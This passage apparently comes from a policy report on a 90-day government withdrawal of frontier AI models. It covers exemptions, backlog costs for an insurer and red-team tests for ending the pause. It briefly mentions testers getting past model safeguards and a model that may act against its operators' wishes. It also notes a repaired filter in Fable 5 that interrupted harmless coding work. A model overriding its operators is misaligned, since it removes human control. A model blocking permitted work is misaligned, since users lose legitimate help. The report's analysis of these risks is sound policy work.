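Giving notice also gives attackers two more weeks to use the models. Blocking the dangerous functions on the first day reduces this risk, but the testers have just shown that people can get around the model's safeguards. If an attack were already under way, the developers should switch the models off at once and restore important services afterward. Customers cannot know whether they will get notice, so they should prepare for a withdrawal without it.

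#### Exemptions

An exemption makes sense when a service is critical and nothing else can do the job. Shelby puts such services in tier 1. A hospital that uses the model to write notes would not qualify, because doctors can write them. A team that searches for unknown flaws in power station software might qualify. In June the government took two weeks to approve a list of more than 100 organizations, but an authority that drew up its list in advance could have it ready on the first day of a pause.

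Exemptions can discourage organizations from building fallbacks. If two banks use the same model, a bank with a fallback would lose access while one without would keep it. To avoid rewarding the unprepared bank, the authority could limit each exemption to 30 days and renew it only if the bank is making progress on a replacement. The exemption should also cover only the critical service, so that the bank can't gain an advantage over competitors by using the model for other work, such as writing marketing material.

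Whether exemptions are safe depends on the danger behind the pause. If the worry is that criminals will misuse the model, access for a few hundred vetted organizations adds little risk. But if the worry is that the model itself may act against its operators' wishes, it could do so at a vetted organization too, so very few organizations, if any, should be exempt.

#### The cost to one office

The insurer from earlier sections shows how much the design matters. Its 20 employees settle 800 claims a day with the newest model. Suppose that with the older one they settle 760. Ninety days contain about 64 working days, so the backlog at the end is

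40 × 64 = 2,560 claims

If the pause had covered all frontier models and the insurer had no weaker model to use, its staff would have settled only 420 a day:

380 × 64 = 24,320 claims

Once the model returns, the office can settle perhaps 80 extra claims a day through overtime. At that rate, it would clear the smaller backlog, from a withdrawal of the newest models, in 32 working days, which is a nuisance for this insurer. The larger backlog, from a shutdown of the same length, would take 304 working days to clear, delaying customers' payments for more than a year after the shutdown ended. The estimate for the older model is a guess, but an insurer could measure it by running that model for a day.

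#### Conditions for return

The parties should agree before a pause begins on what would count as fixing the problem. Lutnick's June letter applied the restrictions "until further notice" and gave no reasons, so customers could not judge how long to plan for. A better condition for ending a pause would be a test that the developers can pass or fail.

The size of that test depends on how low a success rate testers need to show. If they attack the repaired safeguards *n* times and never get through, they can be 95% confident that such attacks succeed less than about 3 ÷ *n* of the time. Showing a rate below 1% takes about 300 failed attacks, and showing one below 0.1% takes about 3,000. This limit applies only to the kinds of attack they tried, and a criminal would look for a different kind, so testers should spend part of the 90 days inventing new attacks.

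Ninety days is a reasonable time to repair a filter, since Anthropic built its new one in under three weeks. It is much too short to make very capable AI reliably safe, so a government that ordered a 90-day withdrawal for that purpose would face the same danger when it ended. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" for this work, and Lifland thinks it will take many years.

The agreement also has to settle what happens on day 90 if the repairs have failed. If the withdrawal expires automatically, the developers may wait it out. If it continues automatically, officials have little reason to hurry and customers cannot plan. One compromise is to let the authority extend it by 30 days at a time, provided that it publishes the test results and an independent body can overrule it. The independent body would need to see any results that are kept secret because they would help attackers.

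The models may behave differently when they come back. Fable 5 returned in July with a filter that interrupted harmless coding work more often, so a customer that switched straight back could have found its programs slower or less reliable than on the older model. The insurer should first send a tenth of its claims to the repaired model and compare the results. If the older model has done the job well for three months, the insurer may decide to keep it.
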